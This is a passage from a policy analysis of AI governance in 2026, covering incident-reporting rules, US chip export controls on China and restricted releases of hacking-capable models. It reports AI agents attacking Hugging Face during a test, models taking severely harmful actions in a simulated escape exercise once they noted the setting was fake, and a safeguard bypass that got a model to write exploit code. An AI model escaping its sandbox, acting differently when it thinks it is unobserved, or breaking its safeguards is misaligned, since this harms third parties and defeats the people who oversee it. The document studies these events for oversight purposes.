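American lawmakers have proposed a reporting duty that would miss much of this. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require reports of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, so it would probably be exempt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan,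 Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report.

Even with equal reporting, rare accidents would take a long time to compare. At a rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a developer would need to run about 470,000 hacking tests to expect 20 break-ins. If a second developer ran the same number of tests and had twice the break-in rate, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be about three in four. More tests would be needed in practice because break-ins cluster, as when four of Anthropic's first six came from a single flawed exercise.

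Researchers could get an answer sooner by simulating accidents. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise with a fake internet and no legitimate way to solve it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A hundred runs per model would be more than enough to detect a difference that large. Outside researchers could run the same exercise on Chinese open models without permission, and compare each with an American model with similar scores on hacking tests.

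The models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise, so they might act differently on the real internet. One developer's models can also vary widely, as Mythos 5 and its successor did, so researchers comparing developers would have to test several models from each.

Testing the models would not test the staff who run them. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the first alert about the ExploitGym agents and the one that led the company to shut the test down. Inspectors could measure response times by staging an escape in each developer's sandbox, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long they took to notice and stop it. Running the same drill at OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba would give better evidence of which of them can be trusted with a dangerous model than their published policies do. The American and Chinese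 governments would have to admit inspectors on equal terms.

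## What chip export controls have done to the countries they target

The United States has tried since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. These controls make AI safer only if they leave China with fewer chips and less computing power, its developers therefore build weaker models, and people then do less harm. There is good evidence that China has much less computing power than the United States. There is weaker evidence on how much of that gap the controls caused, and nobody has measured their effect on harm.

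| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to ship the most powerful AI chips, and machines for making advanced chips, to China |
| October 2023 | Rewrote the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the old ones |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on |
| January 2025 | Capped exports of computing power to most of the world, a rule the next administration dropped in May |
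| April 2025 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then allowed them again that summer |
| January 2026 | Began licensing sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| 19 November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

Part of the chip shortage in China also comes from China's own buying choices, which makes the effect of the American rules harder to isolate. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips, apparently because its policy was to build up domestic chipmakers even if that meant shortages in the near term.

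### Smuggled and rented chips

The largest public estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that reaches China through Malaysia is counted by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia and by China as an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

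Some of those servers are ordinary ones that need no licence. But Nanos and colleagues think many contain AI chips, because those that come through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. They put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. This is strong evidence that expensive servers reach China by indirect routes, though an average price doesn't show which chips are inside or whether the seller had a licence. The firm keeps much of its other evidence for paying customers.

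Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, in Chinese models. Such traces can show that a developer used the chips, but not whether it smuggled them into China or rented them in another country.

Renting chips through foreign cloud services was a large loophole, and it was legal until November 2026. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that these services would give China about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 3 million by the end of 2027. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency had begun mapping this trade by August. The review followed the release of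 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that drew attention to the loophole.

The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. This is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, but a fall that small could have other causes.

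The controls have gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Enforcement has also been slow. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency, and blacklisted Megaspeed only in late November, after the story leaked.

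### How much computing power China has

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. The site is in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units give a rough measure of how much power it can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour and the blur of moving fans suggested that three were running.

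Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. That gave an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3% and 12% if only the Horinger figure is uncertain. A search for bigger Chinese sites found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

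The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But by Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued for another 15 months, Horinger's capacity would fall to about 3% of the record holder's.

Smuggling may have given China more computing power than Huawei's main AI product, the Ascend 910C chip. Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026, which come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 gets about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from 946 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled Nvidia chips would provide 1.8 million if they were equally modern, and less if they were older.

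Leakage is hard to estimate from this because nobody knows how much computing Chinese companies would have bought without controls. Suppose they regained 2.8 million H100-equivalents (1.8 million smuggled and 1 million rented). Leakage is 70% if they would otherwise have bought 4 million, but 28% if they would have bought 10 million. In the earlier hypothetical example, a difference of that size determined whether a restriction was worth having.

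A single site may not represent a country, so national comparisons matter more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Dan Wang put the ratio at about seven to one in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), and Parrack put it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The ratio depends on whether one counts only chips inside China or also those Chinese companies rent abroad.

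ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks, the American government cannot know how China uses computing power. H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed, not its memory or how fast it exchanges data with other chips, both of which affect how quickly a developer can train a model.

Rhodium Group estimates how the ratio of American computing capacity to all the capacity available to Chinese companies would change under two policies. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent American computing through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw licences for the H200 chip.

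| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

At any rate of growth in Chinese chipmaking, the stricter policy leaves a larger gap. But if the stricter policy caused Chinese chipmaking to grow strongly instead of weakly, the ratio in 2030 would be five to one, the same as under the looser policy with weak growth. The long-term effect therefore depends on how much controls speed up China's chip industry, which is an assumption in the scenarios, not an estimate.

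Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with free trade in chips, Alibaba could not have matched Microsoft's spending on its current budget.

The controls still appear to make a large difference. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would happen only if Chinese companies bought the chips.

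### How far Chinese models lag

The usual way to measure China's lag in AI is to pick a test score and count the months between the first American model to reach it and the first Chinese one. Wang puts the lag at six to nine months, and Brookings puts it at several months or more. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to eight months compares open models with closed ones, but the best open models are Chinese, so it measures much of the same gap.

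A model tuned to well-known tests will look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the best systems on each side may be larger than test scores suggest.

The lag may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company who spoke to The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

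Suppose each new Moonshot model matches American models from seven months earlier. With a release every six months, the company's best model would be 7 to 13 months behind, or 10 on average. With one release a year, it would be 7 to 19 months behind, or 13 on average. Users could switch to another Chinese developer's model between releases, so China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's. If Moonshot also had less computing power for each model, its own lag would grow further.

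Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which had not happened when the story appeared. A delay at the Chinese developer Z.AI is harder to attribute to chips. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a flagship model. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Because both restrictions are tightening at once, we could not tell from a longer lag in 2027 which one caused it.

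### How long a control lasts

Toner's point that existing models get cheaper to match affects how long a chip control stays effective. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The "access effect" is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can do it. The "performance effect" is that a given training budget buys more performance each year, so the richest developers keep reaching new abilities first.

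In this example, a leading laboratory can spend $1 billion on training, an excluded company $100 million and a small group $1 million. A dangerous ability costs $1 billion to reach today, and its cost falls tenfold every two years. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell at roughly that pace. Pilz and colleagues give a slightly faster case, in which the cost of training an image-recognition program fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

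| Year | Cost of the dangerous ability | Who can reach it | What the laboratory's $1 billion buys, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Laboratory | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $100 million | Laboratory and company | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | Laboratory and company | $100 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | Everyone in the example | $1 trillion |

Now suppose a control cuts the company's effective budget from $100 million to $10 million. The company then reaches the dangerous ability in year 4 instead of year 2. At this pace, cutting the budget by a factor of *k* delays the company by 2 × log<sub>10</sub>(*k*) years. A hundredfold cut would delay it by four years, and halving the budget by only seven months.

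In another respect, the control's effect does not fade. The company had always been two years behind the laboratory, and cutting its budget to a tenth keeps it four years behind. A chip control can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as the difference in computing lasts, but it only delays when the rival reaches any particular ability. For misuse and loss of control, that date usually matters more than the size of the gap.

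Several things change the length of the delay. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, both of which slow followers relative to leaders. Followers also catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders have little left to gain. If a leader publishes its model's weights or a spy steals them, the follower's training budget no longer matters.

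The example produces a steady lag even without copying, as long as the ratio of budgets stays the same. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, which favours tighter controls, argues instead that the lag has stayed near seven months because Chinese developers distil each American model soon after it appears. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make Kimi K3, but Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for this and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

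The size of the lag is better evidence that something besides computing power helps Chinese developers. At the pace in the example, a developer with a seventh of the computing power should be 20 months behind, more than twice the reported lag. The difference could come from distillation, faster progress in algorithms, or Chinese companies concentrating their chips on training a few models.

### What the lead was used for

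Pilz and colleagues argue that leaders could use the time gained for defence, for example by using their stronger models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker ones. They doubt this would always work, because even a very good model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design.

The lead could also let American developers slow down. Parrack argues that the United States has room to do this because its advantage over China is a large stock of computing power, not just a few months of research. As AI takes over more research and other work, the United States can use that stock to run more AI workers than China can. Parrack also considers the objection that export controls might fail during a slowdown. Rhodium Group describes a similar argument from Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls, who think the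 United States can limit its own speed only if China is slowing too.

So far, American companies seem to have used the lead mainly to go faster. The size of the largest data centre has kept doubling. The companies' pauses in 2026 followed accidents and lasted days or weeks, and the White House accord they signed in September sets no limit on speed. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned after the 2025 block on H20 sales that such steps "might buy time" but were no substitute for a strategy. It recommended attracting talent and funding research, which would help the United States stay ahead but would not by themselves make AI safer.

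Companies' arguments for or against controls also serve their business interests. Anthropic, which has urged the government to tighten controls and stop distillation, competes with Chinese developers. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang argues that stricter rules would push China towards self-reliance, wants to sell chips there.

### How China responded

China has put great effort into making its own chips, but its output is still small compared with Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates in its longer report that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

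Investigators who took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in every one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, to get around the sanctions. Some of China's apparent progress in chipmaking therefore also came from getting around the controls.

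Chinese developers are nonetheless moving work onto these chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). Training a model is harder than running a finished one, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether Chinese chips can do it as the open question. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and the article examines whether that is technically plausible.

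Z.AI has the most ambitious project. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one source, that the company has finished a site containing only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At one gigawatt, the full site would use slightly more power than Colossus 2, but if its chips were only as efficient as those at Horinger, it would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2's capacity.

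It is unclear how much of China's effort to develop its own chips was caused by the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that the effort began years before the AI boom. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, and those sales help fund the next generation.

Scarcity has also encouraged research into doing more with fewer chips. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models three or four times its size. Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* argues that Chinese companies turned to cheaper, more efficient AI because they knew it would take time to match American computing power. In the earlier example, an excluded company with $10 million would reach the dangerous ability in four years. If its research made the cost fall tenfold every 18 months instead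 of every two years, it would get there in three years, and the control would gain one year instead of two. Any methods it published would cut costs for smaller groups too.

Open release is the more worrying response for misuse. A company with few chips cannot serve millions of users itself, but it can publish its weights and let customers supply the hardware. Hugging Face links the spread of efficient open models to the changing supply of chips. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that such models were gaining users outside China by July 2026. If controls contributed to this, they helped make capable models available to people no developer can vet or cut off. But Chinese companies might have published their weights anyway, for commercial reasons such as winning foreign customers.

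On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

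A licensing office could slow the release of the most dangerous open models, something American chip controls cannot do directly. It is uncertain whether it would, because the ministry also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and a simple licence might involve little checking.

### Conflict and cooperation

Chip controls could make AI more dangerous by increasing hostility between China and the United States. Some models of AI races predict that a hostile rival that is slightly behind will take bigger risks. China can also retaliate. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each part of the AI supply chain on a scale where 10,000 means a single supplier. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, which gives the United States and its allies their leverage. Production of gallium, a metal used in electronics, scores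 close to 9,800, and China dominates it. Akimitsu finds that higher prices for such inputs would barely affect the cost of finished products, so the danger is a complete cutoff in supply.

Another argument is that export controls give China less to lose if a war destroys the factories in Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, because China cannot buy the best of them. The counterargument is that China would lose much more than AI chips in a war, including much of its foreign trade and its supply of the less advanced chips it may still buy.

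The 2026 talks suggest that controls and some cooperation can coexist. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group calls the rule the department's biggest technology control of Trump's second term, yet the two leaders still met and discussed AI.

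The talks produced little. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

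China might have signed a firmer agreement without the new rule, or the pressure might have persuaded it to negotiate, since a country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to bargain over limits. One pair of summits cannot show which is true, but it is evidence against the strongest claim, that Beijing will refuse to discuss AI safety while controls are in force.

### From weaker models to less harm

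The estimates of China's chips, data centres and test scores measure lost capability, so we can't tell from them whether the controls have reduced misuse or accidents.

Chip controls affect misuse indirectly. The Chinese state-linked hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude, so they needed no restricted chips. Attackers can also run an open model on far less hardware than it took to train. Chip controls are more likely to help by delaying the next powerful Chinese open model, which would delay attackers in any country who were waiting for it.

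Investigators could test this if they recorded which model each attacker used. They could then compare attacks that need a new model's abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, with attacks that older models already handle, such as writing fraudulent emails. If only the harder attacks jumped in the weeks after a major open release, the release probably caused the rise. Suppose each month of availability led to 200 additional serious break-ins. A rule that delayed the release by four months would have prevented about 800, or fewer if some attackers used stolen access to American models instead.

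Export controls could make accidents either less or more likely. A weaker model is less able to break out of a test environment, but safety tests use computing power, and a developer short of chips may cut those tests to finish training. Chinese developers' published policies do not show which has happened.

Researchers could use the November rule to find out, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. They could run the same simulated escape test, before and after the rule, on new models from companies that rented most of their computing abroad and from companies that relied on chips at home. If the rate of harmful actions fell from 50% to 20% in the first group and from 50% to 40% in the second, the rule would account for about 20 percentage points of the first group's fall, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. With only a handful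 of companies in each group, one unusual developer could distort the result, so researchers would also need to know how many hours each company spent on safety testing and how many real incidents it had.

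## What happened when advanced models were withheld or licensed

Between April and July 2026, AI companies and the US government restricted three groups of models, mainly because the models were good at hacking. The effects should be easier to see than those of chip controls, because a developer can switch off a finished model in an afternoon, while a chip control takes months or years to affect the models a country can build.

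| Model | Restriction | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | Nobody at first, then some US organisations (Mythos 5 only, from 26 June) |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 companies |

### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. They were meant to fix the flaws in their software before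 attackers had a similar model, so Glasswing is an unusually direct test of the use-of-time condition.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. With the restricted model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This is better evidence of uplift than most because it compares the restricted model with an older AI model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

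Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows how far work on the serious flaws had progressed by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| People confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed they were serious | 1,094 |
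| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Nobody had checked some of these flaws before reporting them, because certain maintainers preferred to get reports directly. Anthropic expected many more patches, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

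Giving more people the model would have uncovered flaws in volunteer projects faster than anyone could fix them, and one unpatched flaw can be enough for an attacker. This is a good reason to keep the model from attackers while the backlog lasts, but a weaker reason to keep it from companies that can repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, though Anthropic doesn't say how serious those were.

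Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group on a private Discord channel that guessed the model's web address and entered through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access about two weeks later. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. A foreign intelligence service could have gained access the same way and would probably not have disclosed it.

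In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Each new partner strengthens the defence but also adds a way for access to leak. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the best security tools. At that scale, leaks would be almost certain, and a developer would have to rely on monitoring users.

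### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. On 30 April, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in three. GPT-5.5's pass rate on the institute's expert-level tasks was 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

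The institute, or AISI, later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Each result comes from only ten attempts, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

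GPT-5.5 did not completely end the head start, because OpenAI could still refuse dangerous requests and ban users. The release of an open-weight model better marks when attackers could work unsupervised. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July, about 16 weeks after Glasswing began. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American government test of the model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the 32-step attack, and it succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

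Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploiting flaws in well-protected software. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so with about 20. The head start against open models was therefore about 16 weeks for a simple network and longer for a browser.

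There is no count of the attacks that Glasswing prevented. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, but the NCSC found that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses. The partners may have fixed the new weaknesses in time, or attackers may never have needed them.

Researchers could test this by running Kimi K3 on old versions of the partners' software. If it found 2,000 of the 10,000 serious flaws, and the partners had fixed those before 27 July, Glasswing would have removed 2,000 flaws that people using that model could have found. The number of attacks prevented would be lower, since attackers would not have exploited every flaw.

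Organisations outside Glasswing also benefit when a partner fixes software they use. They benefit more if they can learn what the partners found, but confidentiality agreements at first prevented partners from sharing this. Anthropic relaxed the agreements in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either version. The policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

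The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans therefore lost access too, including the defenders Anthropic had chosen for Mythos 5. Those defenders could presumably still use Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover older models.

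The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

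If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so it stood to gain from this finding. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, also thought the government had overreacted.

Officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, according to a single-source account mentioned by Tech Policy Press. Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any earlier model, so such a group could gain far more from it. That fear could justify shutting down Mythos 5 during an investigation, but it would be a weaker reason to withdraw Fable 5 from ordinary customers unless officials also thought Fable 5's safeguards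 were failing.

On 26 June, the department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. The shutdown therefore led to a measurable change in Fable 5's safeguards, although attackers could still get the same help from other models.

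Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such bypasses. Each bypass would be rated on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scale would give governments a better basis for deciding when to withdraw a model, provided someone other than the developer checked the scores.

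### What allied countries lost

Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, and that some businesses had to stop work partway through a task. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that loses access may face attackers with better tools than its own.

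They consider this mostly a future danger, because basic security failures still account for most successful break-ins. They also cite a 2024 IBM study that found organisations making extensive use of AI and automation for security saved an average of over $2 million per breach. Those organisations may have had larger security budgets and better staff. The study covers ordinary security tools, so we can't use it to estimate what an ally lost by going without Fable 5 for 19 days.

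The longer-term harm depends on what the allies do next. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says European and Asian customers are already looking for more reliable suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may choose Chinese AI instead. A hospital that moved to an open-weight model would no longer have to worry about a sudden American order, but it might have weaker defences. If many customers moved, they would strengthen the developers whose models nobody can withdraw. This would count against the directive under the response condition, even if it had stopped some attacks in June.

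### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but let only about 20 companies use it. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices had asked for the limit, the first such request before a model's release. The government approved the companies, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found its criteria unclear. The limit was reportedly meant to let intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile groups could use the model.

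OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. The delay could have prevented harm only if attackers would have used the model in those two weeks, got past its safeguards and done more with it than with GPT-5.5. Defenders also lost little, because the wait was short and they could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) still opposed making this release process permanent, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners.

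The value of such a short delay depends on how people use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Mills does not report that the tests found a new danger. OpenAI also planned to use the preview to learn how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work, which would be useful even if the government's tests found nothing.

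Choosing OpenAI's customers did nothing about OpenAI's own use of its models, and its agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the public launch.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a standing version of this arrangement. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order asks developers to give the government access 30 days before release and to share the model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure, which would give those operators a head start like the one Glasswing's partners had.

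The order expressly does not require a licence. A White House official told Mills that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can't safely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a progressive think tank and a critic of the administration, though it accepts that another government might also have acted against Mythos. It mainly objects that officials can secretly choose who gets early access, and so could favour one political party or a company they had invested in.

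The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Sharing matters for allied defence because if American water companies get a model 30 days early and British ones do not, the British companies will have had no time to prepare when attackers get it.

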